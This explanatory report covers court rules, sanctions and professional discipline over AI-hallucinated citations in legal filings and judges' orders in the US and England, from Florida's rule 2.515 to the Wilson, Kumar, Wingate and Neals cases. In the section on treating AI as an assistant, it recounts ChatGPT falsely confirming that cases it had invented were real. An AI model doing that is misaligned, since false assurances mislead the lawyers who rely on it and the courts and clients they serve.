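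The clause on authorities is also stricter than the one on "good grounds", which a signer vouches for only to the best of his knowledge. It has no such limit, so on a literal reading even a careful person's mistake breaches it. After notice and a hearing, judges may punish a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, but they don't have to, so a signer's care will probably affect what penalty, if any, they choose.

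The state rule requires less about facts than Miami-Dade did. The Miami-Dade certificate would have covered the invented police testimony in Stephen Aarons's New Mexico brief, but the state rule's new clause would not have, because it applies only to legal authorities.

The phrase "accurately cited" may also cause trouble, since the opinion does not define it. A brief can give the right name, volume and page for a case that held the opposite of what the lawyer claims. If judges treat that as an accurate citation, the clause will not cover many of the errors that Judge Robinson found in *Lexos*. Broward's certificate was clearer because it referred to paraphrase and legal analysis.

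According to the court's commentary, the rule's main purpose is uniformity, because the circuits had issued differing orders on disclosure and certification. The justices adopted the rule on their own motion, without first asking for comments. It took effect on June 15, but the court accepted comments until August 11 and reserved the option of hearing oral argument.

The amended rule binds only state courts. On May 27, one day before the amendment, a federal judge in Orlando issued the *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2026). Every filing in the case had to carry one of two certificates, word for word and under penalty of perjury. Filers who used AI had to describe how and swear that they had personally read every cited case. Filers who did not use AI had to swear to that "after diligent inquiry"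 and acknowledge a duty to read every cited case, but they did not have to swear that they had done so. The inquiry requirement is still useful because it would have obliged a signer in Cooper's position to ask his colleagues how they had written the brief.

### Reminders, certificates and bans elsewhere

Most guidance elsewhere is milder. Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI* lists 357 entries that suggest caution, 145 that require disclosure, verification or both, and five that prohibit AI. The list includes decisions in individual cases, and one entry can fall into several categories, so these figures are not shares of all courts. The list also groups disclosure with verification, so it does not show how many judges want to know where a text came from rather than only whether it is accurate.

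| Approach | What the filer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Observe existing duties | Arkansas Supreme Court's warning about putting confidential information into AI tools |
| Disclosure | Say how they used AI | Manitoba's Court of King's Bench, 2023 |
| Disclosure and certification | Say whether they used AI and vouch for the result | Federal district courts in Nebraska and Hawaii |
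| Certification alone | Vouch for the citations, whatever their origin | Florida's rule 2.515 |
| Prohibition | Keep AI out of specified work | Judge Sharon Coleman, Northern District of Illinois |

Coleman forbids lawyers to draft memoranda with AI. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) points out that a lawyer could still find an invented case through AI research and then write the memorandum himself. Some courts have introduced disclosure forms. In *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Filings* (2025), the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of California announced an official form for disclosing and certifying AI use from January 2026.

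Other judges see no need for an order. The law firm Baker Botts reports that the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, does not plan to issue one, although Judge Leonie Brinkema warned in June 2026 that lawyers who cite nonexistent cases should expect sanctions. The Illinois Supreme Court advises the state's judges not to require disclosure, but the advice is not binding and several require it anyway. In Texas, the chief justice has said that his court will discuss a complete ban on AI in legal proceedings, according to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026).

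Federal appeals courts have also disagreed. In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a certificate stating either that no AI had drafted the filing or that a human had reviewed the output for accuracy. Many lawyers replied that they were already responsible for accuracy, and in June 2024 the court dropped the plan. The Tenth Circuit has now adopted a similar requirement. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) describes it as a rule for filings that use AI, under which lawyers and people without lawyers will have to certify, from the start of 2027, that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations. Judges will be able to treat the affected issue as waived or even dismiss the appeal, so a client could lose an argument because of a lawyer's false certificate.

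### Colorado: everyone who drafts must sign

Most orders put the duty on the person who signs the filing, but a standing order in Colorado's federal district court requires every filing to include an AI certificate signed by everyone who helped draft it. If they used AI, each of them must certify that the filer "or another human" has reviewed the AI-drafted language for accuracy, and that the citations refer to real authorities.

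If this requirement had applied in *Lexos*, Sandeep Seth, who asked ChatGPT for the cases, would have had to sign a statement that his four co-signers could read, so they would have learned about ChatGPT before filing. But the words "or another human" weaken the requirement, because each drafter can certify a review that he only assumes someone else did.

In April 2026 the plaintiff in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition* challenged what appears to be this order. He argued that it violated the First Amendment by compelling speech, denied him due process and equal protection, intruded on his work product (protected material that a party or lawyer prepares for a case) and amounted to legislating from the bench. Judge Nina Wang called the arguments meritless without explaining further. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) gives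 a fuller defence. Courts routinely compel statements in briefs, such as word counts and the names of those who funded an outside party's brief, and nobody thinks these rules raise serious free-speech questions. That reasoning is persuasive, but Wang did not adopt it, and a trial judge's brief ruling on her own court's order does not bind other judges.

### The proposal to amend Rule 11

The day after Florida's amendment, Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Jacksonville, wrote to the committee that drafts the federal civil rules. In her *Rules Suggestion* (Barksdale, 2026), she proposed adding a fifth item to the list of things a signer certifies under Rule 11, that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited." She hoped to prevent more standing orders from judges who see a gap in the rule. Her letter refers to Rule 11(a), but the list is in Rule 11(b).

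Barksdale's wording is nearly the same as Florida's, but it would have a different effect. Because Rule 11 requires only a reasonable inquiry, a lawyer who checked properly and still missed a false citation would comply with her version but breach Florida's. Her version would add little to Rule 11, except that signers could no longer overlook the requirement.

Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Advisory Committee on Civil Rules meeting* dates the committee's autumn meeting to October 21, 2026. U.S. Courts lists her suggestion and the October agenda book, but no decision on her text. The wider outlook for federal rules on AI is poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the effort, amid worries that rules would burden lawyers and that AI is hard to define. That description may refer mainly to rules on AI-generated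 evidence, which the separate evidence committee declined to advance in May 2026, according to Baker Botts.

Others want larger changes. In *Proposed Rule*, the lawyer Jonathon Moseley (2025) asked the civil rules committee to expand Rule 11 to exclude AI. In *Harboring No Hallucinations*, Alberto Rodriguez (2026) would allow AI but toughen sanctions. He wants the rule to define a reasonable inquiry into AI output, and he would drop the bad-faith test that some courts apply when a judge acts on their own initiative. He would also abolish the 21-day period for withdrawing a challenged filing if it contains hallucinations.

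### Is an extra statement worth having?

A person can generate a brief in minutes, and a judge may then spend hours establishing that the authorities it cites do not exist. The Orlando order responds to this imbalance by warning that a sanction may exceed what proper research would have cost, so that filers save nothing by skipping the research. The order also gives filers notice. Raymond Brescia, a law professor whose work Rodriguez discusses, points out that sanctions come after the harm, while a disclosure rule can prompt filers to check their work beforehand.

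Such a prompt could help even someone who knows the law. A form that required Cooper to say whether anyone had used AI might have led him to ask his colleagues about the *Lexos* briefs. A specific certificate can also give a judge evidence of bad faith where the law requires it, because someone who falsely swears that she read every case has probably done more than make a careless mistake.

Esquire Solutions says mandatory disclosure might also help law firms by revealing hidden AI use to supervising lawyers, who can then deal with it. It cites the business professor Ethan Mollick, who found that many workers hide their use of AI, partly because they believe people think less of AI-made work. But the same belief gives lawyers a reason to hide AI use from judges, and a disclosure rule doesn't help if a lawyer lies and no one finds out.

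The *Judicature* article made most of the case against disclosure orders in 2023. Existing rules already hold whoever signs a filing responsible for its citations. Orders that differ from judge to judge leave lawyers unsure what they must do, and National Law Review adds that lawyers may start work before they know which judge they will get. Vague definitions add to the uncertainty, because a lawyer may not know whether she has to disclose using Grammarly to correct her prose. Broad orders may also reveal a lawyer's methods to the other side and discourage people from using tools that could help those who cannot afford a lawyer.

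*Judicature* also predicted that AI would soon be part of ordinary search engines and word processors, which would make disclosure less and less informative. If nearly every filing says that AI was used, a judge cannot use the disclosure to decide which filings to check. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates (students who work at law firms over the summer) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

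Florida's rule requires no statement about AI, so it avoids the problems of defining AI, encouraging concealment and discouraging use. It still duplicates existing duties, since a signer who cited an invented case could hardly have had "good grounds" for that argument under the old wording either. The duplication seems more defensible for people without lawyers, many of whom have never read a rule on signatures. The rule also does not by itself ensure that signers read the cases they cite. Unless a court also requires links or copies of those cases, it learns that a signer's statement was false only when someone else looks up the citation.

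### What the counts of fake citations show

National Law Review concludes that disclosure requirements "of all kinds" are not working. It cites more than 1,500 hallucinations that courts or opponents had caught in the United States over three years, including over 650 in the first months of 2026. Rodriguez similarly infers from a growing number of cases that Rule 11 sanctions have failed to deter lawyers. Neither inference is reliable, and the trend has since changed.

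The best-known count comes from Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who started a database of cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases from courts around the world by late November 2026. The quarterly number fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models. Henderson reports that he also credits greater awareness of hallucinations, which court orders might have helped raise.

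The recent fall is probably smaller than it looks. The four 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported only 712 cases in the database around December 2025. Cases were then arriving at five or six a day, or fewer than 200 a month, which is too few to explain the difference. Charlotin seems to have added some older decisions late, and he may still add more to the latest quarters.

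The barrister Matthew Lee had counted 76 British cases by September 3 (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) and 100 by October 28 (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Lee includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, so his total is not directly comparable with Charlotin's. The American totals also conflict. In October 2026, the software vendor Vaquill AI counted 1,492 American cases in Charlotin's database, fewer than National Law Review had reported nationwide in June.

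Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* tracks decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which the court discussed AI use without confirming it. The database is not meant to count every fake citation. A false citation is included only if an opponent or a judge notices it, the court writes about it, and Charlotin learns of the decision. A new standing order can therefore raise the total just by making judges more suspicious.

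Growing use of AI can also hide an order's success. Suppose the number of AI-assisted filings doubles and an order cuts the share with fake citations by a third. The number of filings with fake citations still rises by a third. It would have doubled without the order, but nobody can tell that from the total alone.

A falling count is no better as evidence that the rule worked. Charlotin's figure fell in the quarter after Florida's rule took effect in mid-June 2026, but it had already fallen in the previous quarter. Decisions also lag behind filings, by almost seven months in *Lexos*, so many decisions from the summer of 2026 must concern papers signed before the rule changed.

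The errors may also be changing. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the errors are now often false quotations or false statements of law. These are harder to spot than a nonexistent case. If AI models now invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the number of recorded errors could fall faster than the actual number.

None of these counts has a comparison group, but researchers could build one. Many federal courts assign cases to judges at random, and some judges have AI orders while others in the same courthouse do not. Researchers could sample filings from both groups, including those nobody has challenged, look up every cited case and compare the error rates. In Florida, they could compare circuits that had local AI orders before June 2026 with any that had none, then see whether any difference in error rates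 disappeared once the same rule applied to all of them.

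## An Ohio suspension and the professional duties of lawyers

Rule 11 and Florida's signature rule govern court filings, while a lawyer's licence depends on separate conduct rules that state supreme courts adopt and enforce. On November 24, 2026, the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four fake cases generated by an AI tool. An indefinitely suspended lawyer in Ohio must wait at least two years before applying to return. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) also describes misconduct unrelated to AI, so the suspension alone does not reliably show how Ohio punishes a fake citation.

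### Four missing cases and 1,395 pages

Wilson represented Safe Choice, a security company, in a lawsuit against the city of Cleveland that had moved from state to federal court. On May 4, 2025, she filed a brief opposing the city's request to end the case early. About two weeks later, the city told the court that four of the cases she cited did not exist and that she had attributed quotes to other cases that did not contain them. Judge Pamela Barker could not find the four cases either. On September 25, she gave Wilson four days to file copies or explain why she couldn't.

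Wilson emailed the judge's staff 15 minutes after the deadline and attached 1,395 pages of case law, which she described as every case cited in her brief, but the four cases were not included. In *Safe Choice, LLC v. City of Cleveland* (US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, 2025), Barker wrote that Wilson first claimed she had meant to remove the four cases and had filed the wrong version of the brief. At a hearing on October 15, she produced three unrelated cases, then conceded she could not find the ones she had cited. She said she had sent so many pages because she had read only the short docket summary of the order and thought the judge wanted every case. That may be true, although even the summary referred to "several" cases.

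Wilson told Barker that she found case law with Amicus, an AI program from the legal research company Casemine. Casemine advertises it as "trained on the whole body of law" and designed to provide authentic sources.

She had also misrepresented seven real cases. She cited one for a point about conspiracy and another for a point about punitive damages, but the word "conspiracy" never appears in the first opinion, nor "punitive" in the second. A word search would have exposed both errors. The brief Wilson said she had meant to file contained the same seven misrepresentations.

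Barker criticised Wilson for not simply admitting that the cases did not exist, but did not hold her in contempt. Later that month the court ordered Wilson to pay $7,500 within 30 days for violating Rule 11. She also had to send the order to her client, the local bar association and the state court. Wilson agreed to pay $250 a month, which would have taken two and a half years. By her disciplinary hearing in March 2026 she had paid nothing and had not sent the order to the state court.

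### How much of the suspension was about AI

The bar association's complaint covered five client matters. Wilson owed more than $647,000 in judgments, including the $7,500 sanction, which was just over 1% of the total. Most of the rest was a $625,000 malpractice judgment won by a couple she had represented in a dispute with a roofing company. The couple sued the company in November 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

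Court News Ohio reports two rule violations from the Cleveland case: making an argument the law did not support, and knowingly disobeying an obligation imposed by a court. Only the first concerns what the AI tool produced. Kasler (2026), in *The Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends a lawyer for citing fake cases*, reports that the justices also found that Wilson had made false statements to a judge who asked where she got the cases. Wilson chose those answers herself, even if Amicus invented the cases.

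The opinion lists five aggravating factors, which both sides had accepted: a dishonest or selfish motive, a pattern of misconduct, multiple offences, harm to vulnerable victims and failure to make restitution. Few of these, if any, would probably apply to a lawyer who files one unchecked brief and promptly corrects it.

An older Colorado case gives a rough idea of the penalty for lying about an AI error when the lawyer has not also neglected other clients. In 2023 Zachariah Crabill discovered before a hearing that ChatGPT had invented cases in his motion. He did not withdraw it, and when the judge asked about the citations he blamed an intern. He told the truth six days later. Colorado's disciplinary judge suspended him for a year and a day but required him to serve only 90 days if he completed probation. The Georgia prosecutor who repeatedly filed false citations lost the right to appear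 before that state's Supreme Court for six months. The courts and their rules differ, but the comparison suggests that Wilson's treatment of her other clients and her unpaid debts added a good deal to her penalty.

### From a court's fine to a lost licence

A sanction can lead to a disciplinary case when the judge refers the lawyer to a disciplinary body or makes the lawyer send it the sanctions order. In Ohio, a local bar association can then file a complaint with the state's Board of Professional Conduct. A panel hears the evidence, the board recommends a penalty, and the Ohio Supreme Court decides.

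The federal court fined Wilson about five months after she filed the brief, but she was not suspended until 13 months later. Her disciplinary hearing was in March 2026. In June, the board recommended an indefinite suspension (Court News Ohio, *Board of Professional Conduct Files Disciplinary Case Reports and Recommendations*, 2026), and the Supreme Court of Ohio imposed it in November.

During this delay, a lawyer can help or harm her case. Under Ohio's rules, mitigating factors include full disclosure, timely restitution, a clean disciplinary record and penalties already imposed elsewhere. Wilson told the panel that she had struggled to keep up with her work and that the hearing would give her a chance to "recalibrate". The court noted that she had made no payments. Even four instalments of $250 before the hearing would have been some evidence of effort.

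Another Ohio lawyer reached the first stage of this process in the same month as Wilson's hearing. In *State of Ohio v. Malikhi Jermaine Coleman* (2026), the Ohio Court of Appeals sanctioned William Norman, a lawyer in a criminal appeal, for filing papers with hallucinated facts and with quotations that were not in the record. The court ordered him to pay $2,000 and referred him to the state's disciplinary counsel, who can investigate but has no duty to seek a suspension.

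### Competence and candour under ABA Opinion 512

John Ferrell, who chairs the Ohio State Bar Association's grievance committee, said in Kasler's report that much of this fits within existing conduct rules, because citing a fake case is a violation whether or not AI produced it. The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body, had taken a similar approach in July 2024 in Formal Opinion 512, its main guidance on generative AI. The opinion, which is advisory, applies the ABA's Model Rules of Professional Conduct to AI. Those rules bind lawyers only in the versions their states adopt.

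Rule 1.1 requires competence, meaning the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation a task reasonably needs. Under Opinion 512, lawyers must reasonably understand what their AI tool can and can't do, and they may breach this rule if they rely on its output without an appropriate degree of independent checking. A lawyer can breach the rule through carelessness, without any intent to deceive.

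Rule 3.3 requires candour to the court. A lawyer may not "knowingly" make a false statement of fact or law, and must correct a false statement of material fact or law that she made earlier. "Knowingly" means with actual knowledge, which a disciplinary body can infer from the circumstances. A lawyer who cites an invented case believing it is real has therefore probably breached Rule 1.1 but not the ban on knowing falsehoods. Once she learns of the error, she must correct it.

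By that reasoning, Wilson's candour problem began in May 2025, when the city told the court that the four cases did not exist. She had until the October hearing to check and admit the error. The duty to correct gives lawyers a strong reason to check a citation as soon as an opponent questions it. But it could also tempt them not to check, since they have nothing to correct until they know of an error. Disciplinary bodies can limit that temptation by inferring that a lawyer who ignored a warning knew of the error.

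*Artificial Intelligence for Lawyers and Judicial Officers*, a nonbinding guide by staff at the Ohio Board of Professional Conduct published in April 2026, goes further. It says that filing fictitious citations "will likely constitute" a knowing false statement. That is hard to reconcile with the word "knowingly" if the lawyer never looked at the cases. The competence rule already covers the lawyer's failure to check, so there is no need to stretch the rule on deception.

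### How much checking each task needs

Under Opinion 512, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. The Ohio guide is stricter in places.

| Task | ABA Opinion 512 (2024) | Ohio staff guide (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Citing law to a court | Review the analysis and citations, and correct errors before filing | Cross-check citations, quotations, legal propositions and holdings |
| Summarising documents | Checking a sample may be enough if it shows that the tool is accurate | Check against the originals as thoroughly as for legal research |
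| Generating ideas | Less review may be enough, especially with a legal tool the lawyer knows well | A person must still review the output |
| Advising clients | Never leave this to the tool alone | Never delegate professional judgment to the tool |

The ABA's example of summarising involves many long contracts. A lawyer could check some of the tool's summaries against the originals and, if they are accurate, rely on the tool for the rest. Ohio's staff were writing about pleadings, briefs and transcripts, where an error could easily reach a judge.

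Sampling saves time but misses rare errors. Suppose a tool gets 20 of 1,000 summaries wrong and a lawyer checks 50 at random. She has about a 36% chance of finding no errors, and would then rely on all 20 wrong summaries. That risk may be acceptable in a first sort of contracts, but it would be reckless in a case like that of Stephen Aarons, the New Mexico lawyer whose summary of a murder trial contained invented testimony. Ohio's approach would have caught that error, but a lawyer who checks a whole summary against the transcript may save little time by using AI.

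Opinion 512 also allows that a tool made for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has good reason to trust it from past experience. Wilson's tool was made for legal work, and she still ended up with four invented cases. The opinion requires lawyers to review the citations in any court filing, including a brief like hers, whatever tool they use, but the allowance could easily mislead someone who takes a vendor's advertising at face value. Ohio's staff make the opposite mistake when they write that AI products can draw only on their training data, since many now search legal databases as well.

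The staff also cite Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, who argues that having a human in the loop is not enough because the reviewer's expertise matters. Expertise helps reviewers spot bad legal reasoning. It helped less in *Lexos*, where two very experienced lawyers never opened the cited cases, a check that requires little expertise.

### An AI tool as a non-lawyer assistant

Rule 5.3 requires a lawyer who supervises paralegals, investigators or outside contractors to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their conduct fits the lawyer's own professional duties. Opinion 512 draws on this rule and on earlier ABA guidance about outside services. The Ohio Board of Professional Conduct's staff say that a lawyer who uses AI-generated content must verify it, just as she would a non-lawyer's work.

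Treating the tool as an assistant means that a lawyer should find out what it is good at before giving it work, protect confidential information, and review what comes back. She cannot excuse an error by blaming the tool, just as she could not blame a paralegal for a brief she signed.

However, the comparison fails in some important ways. A lawyer can ask a paralegal whether he read a case, and a paralegal who lies risks his job. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Steven Schwartz received false confirmation from ChatGPT that the cases it had invented were real. A paralegal who has correctly cited 20 cases has also shown that he knows how to look them up. Past performance is a weaker guide with a language model, which may still invent an obscure citation after getting 20 famous ones right.

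Rule 5.3 makes a lawyer responsible for an assistant's misconduct if she ordered or approved it, or if she was a manager or supervisor who knew of it in time to limit the harm and did nothing. A lawyer who never noticed an AI tool's invented cases might escape blame under that test alone, but she is still responsible under her own duty of competence and, in federal court, Rule 11. Comparing AI to an assistant is therefore useful for deciding how to choose and supervise a tool, but it should not replace the rules on the lawyer's own work.

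### When a supervisor answers

Rule 5.1 covers the supervision of other lawyers. Partners and other managers must make reasonable efforts to adopt measures that give reasonable assurance that everyone follows the conduct rules, and a direct supervisor must make similar efforts for the lawyers she supervises. Under Opinion 512, managers must therefore set clear policies on AI, and firms must train lawyers and staff. If an associate cites a fake case in a filing, a partner breaches Rule 5.1 only if she failed to take reasonable steps beforehand, or knew of the error in time to limit the harm and did not act.

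Rule 5.2 protects a junior lawyer only when she follows a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty. Whether a case exists is not arguable, so the rule would probably not protect an associate who left invented citations in a senior colleague's draft.

In July 2025, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama, Anna Manasco, publicly reprimanded three lawyers from the firm Butler Snow over citations that ChatGPT had invented, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. One of them, William Lunsford, led the practice group and had not checked the motions. His punishment was a court sanction rather than professional discipline, and Manasco based it on his responsibility for the filings, not on a finding that he had supervised badly under Rule 5.1. A manager whose name is not on a brief would not have that responsibility, so probably only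 a supervision rule would apply to him.

### *Ayinde* and its demands on managers in England and Wales

Judges in England and Wales addressed those managers directly. On June 6, 2025, Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson decided two cases together in the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025). Both were *Hamid* hearings, in which the court uses its power to call in lawyers who may have breached their duties to it.

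In *Ayinde*, a law centre's solicitor and paralegal instructed a barrister, Sarah Forey, in a claim against a London council. The claim cited five fake cases, according to Legal IT Insider's *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI* (2025). Forey denied using AI to draft it. The judges reasoned that she had either deliberately cited fake cases or lied about using AI, and that either would be contempt of court.

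*Al-Haroun* was an £89.4 million claim against two banks. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) describes how the client did the research himself and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, relied on it. Eighteen of the cases cited did not exist. The American comparison with supervised staff would not fit here, because the client did not work for Hussain, but Hussain still had to check what he put before the court.

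The judges did not start contempt proceedings against either lawyer, although they thought the evidence against Forey was strong enough to justify them. Their reasons included her inexperience and unanswered questions about the people who had trained and supervised her. They referred her to the barristers' regulator, and referred Hussain and the law centre's solicitor to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). They also warned that their leniency towards Forey set no precedent. In the worst cases, deliberately using false material to interfere with justice is a crime with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

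Edge (2025), writing for the barristers' chambers 11KBW, which acted in the case, summarises what the judges now expect. A public admonishment will rarely be enough for a lawyer who puts fake material before a court. Heads of chambers and managing partners must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone providing legal services understands and follows their duties when using AI. In future hearings, the court may ask whether those leaders did.

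Managers of American law firms already have a similar duty under Rule 5.1. The demand is more striking for heads of chambers, because most barristers are self-employed and share premises and staff without working for the head. The threat to ask about leadership also means a managing partner may have to explain the firm's training after a single bad brief, even if no regulator has opened a case. A written policy might satisfy a court that asks only whether the leaders did something. To learn whether the measures worked, judges would need to ask how the firm checks that its lawyers follow them.

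### What English regulators have done since

The High Court also urged regulators to consider steps beyond guidance. Most of the visible activity since then has been referrals and investigations. The Upper Tribunal (2026), which hears immigration appeals, has applied *Ayinde* to lawyers suspected of submitting AI-generated citations. In February 2026 the Law Society of Ireland's *Solicitors under probe after false case citations* (2026) reported that the SRA would investigate two immigration solicitors. Tahir Mohammed had drafted an application that cited nonexistent or irrelevant cases, and reported himself. Zubair Rasheed had signed a claim form containing false citations.

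In *Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop*, Judge Grimshaw criticised a solicitor and Kossar Qureshi, a director of the firm AML Legal, over false authorities in appeal documents. Solicitor News' *Judge refers solicitors to SRA over AI-generated fake case citations* reports another referral, this one covering both lawyers and the firm. If the SRA brings charges against Qureshi, the outcome could show how much checking a regulator expects from a firm's director.

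The first disciplinary ruling concerned Abhishek Kumar, a registered foreign lawyer who was already facing charges over a criminal conviction for knowingly employing someone who had no right to work in the UK. In March 2026 he defended himself with a document that contained AI-generated citations and misleading quotations. When the Solicitors Regulation Authority asked about it, he used AI to write the reply, which contained more false citations. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal struck him off in July in *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Abhishek Kumar* (2026).

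The SRA accused Kumar of breaching several duties, including those to act with integrity and not to mislead the tribunal, but did not allege dishonesty. The tribunal found the AI charges proved, except for typographical errors in some citations, which it considered too minor to be misconduct. According to Law Gazette, the panel stressed that it would have struck him off for the AI conduct alone. That is a harsher penalty than Crabill received for lying to a judge, although Kumar had repeated the error after a direct warning. Kumar's case was also much quicker than Wilson's, taking less than five months from the first document to the ruling, partly because Kumar had sent the false citations to the regulator itself.

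Kumar's case is little guide to how the tribunal would treat a solicitor who files one bad brief and admits it. The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse in the year to July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *A lawyer fed AI citations to his own regulator*, so more rulings may follow.

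## Two federal judges withdraw orders drafted with AI

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors of the kind courts fine lawyers for. Henry Wingate's ruling had blocked a Mississippi law, and Julien Neals's, in New Jersey, had let an investor lawsuit proceed. Someone on each judge's staff had used an AI tool, and lawyers in the two cases noticed the mistakes. Nobody fined or suspended either judge, and for about three months neither publicly explained what had happened.

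### What was wrong with the rulings

Wingate's order of July 20 temporarily stopped Mississippi from enforcing a law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) lists the errors an appeals court later found in the order. It named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case, quoted four phrases that do not appear in the law, including "institutional bias", and cited declarations from four people who may not exist. The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days after the order was issued, and Wingate replaced it the next day.

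Wingate (2025) wrote to the federal courts' Administrative Office in October that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to summarise public information from the case file. In ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame*, the former judge Shira Scheindlin says that a clerk usually writes the first draft and the judge then reviews it very carefully.

On June 30, Neals declined to dismiss a suit that investors had brought against the company CorMedix. His opinion stayed on the docket for about three weeks, until a defence lawyer wrote to him on July 22. According to Senator Chuck Grassley's later summary, the lawyer complained that the opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they denied making, quoted passages that are not in the cited decisions, and got the outcomes of some cases backwards. The letter did not mention AI, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible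 AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. Neals issued a corrected opinion in late August and again declined to dismiss the suit.

Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had done legal research with ChatGPT without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers already banned generative AI for research and drafting, as did the intern's law school, but he had announced the chambers' ban only orally.

Both judges said that an early draft had reached the docket by mistake, before the usual rounds of review. Neither said who had posted it or whether he had read it. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that Wingate signed the order. If he had not checked it, his signature was a nominal sign-off. The two letters share some identical sentences, so they should not count as fully independent accounts.

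Wingate's explanation is also incomplete, because a single skipped review can explain only the first order. According to Robinson, the corrected order still cited a case that does not exist, and the news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned that citation in July 2025. Either Wingate's chambers skipped the review again or the review failed to catch the citation.

### Would the new safeguards have worked?

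Each judge told the Administrative Office what he had changed in his chambers.

| Judge | New safeguard | Would it have stopped the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Wingate | A second law clerk independently reviews every draft before he sees it | Only if nobody can post a draft that has skipped this review |
| Wingate | Staff print all cited cases from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach them to the final draft | It would have exposed the nonexistent case, but not the invented parties, declarations or quotations from the law |
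| Neals | A written ban on generative AI for research and drafting | Perhaps, if the intern had missed or misunderstood the oral ban |
| Neals | A stronger version of his existing multi-level review | Probably not, because the draft skipped that review |

Printing the cases is the most useful of these changes, because nobody can print an invented case from Westlaw. A draft with no cases attached is also visibly unfinished, but that helps only if the person who posts orders looks for the attachments, and Wingate did not mention such a check. Both judges blamed a posting mistake, but neither described any new control over posting.

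Neals's written ban makes it harder for staff to claim they did not know the rule. But his intern had apparently ignored the law school's ban as well. In Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, warns that interns now learn to write with AI before they arrive and may assume they can use it at work. She wrote guidelines for her chambers instead of banning AI. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, also lets his staff use AI, but they must clear new tools with him and check all AI-generated content in Westlaw or Lexis. If Neals's intern had followed Rodriguez's rules, those checks would have caught most of the citation errors in the opinion.

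### How a judge answers for an error

Federal judges have no equivalent of Rule 11, as the law professor Christina Frohock points out in Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use*. A judge can order a lawyer to explain a false citation, but a lawyer who finds one in a judge's order can only ask about it. When Mississippi's lawyers asked Wingate about his order, he replied that "no further explanation is warranted".

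Wingate and Neals gave their explanations only after Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them on October 6, 2025. News From The States notes that his letter to Wingate was an oversight inquiry, not a subpoena. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, Grassley argued that federal judges should meet a higher standard than lawyers because their rulings bind people. He also asked both judges to put the original rulings back on the docket. The judges kept the rulings out of public view, partly for fear that people without lawyers might cite them. A copy clearly marked as withdrawn would have dealt with that risk and kept the evidence public.

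An appeal can undo a faulty ruling, but slowly. On October 22, 2026, fifteen months after Wingate's first order, the Fifth Circuit threw out the longer-lasting injunction he issued later and sent the case to a different judge. The majority described "extraordinarily grave errors" but imposed no sanction. AI was only part of the reason for the decision, since the majority also thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. The judges did not decide whether the Mississippi law is constitutional. Arrington reports that the state can enforce the law again in the meantime, so some of the harm from the judge's errors fell on the teachers, students and parents who had sued.

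Anyone can also file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge. The chief judge of the circuit screens it first and may dismiss it. In December 2025, a chief judge dismissed a Justice Department complaint unrelated to AI, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. If a complaint isn't dismissed, a council of judges can censure the judge or temporarily stop assigning him new cases, but only Congress can remove him, by impeachment.

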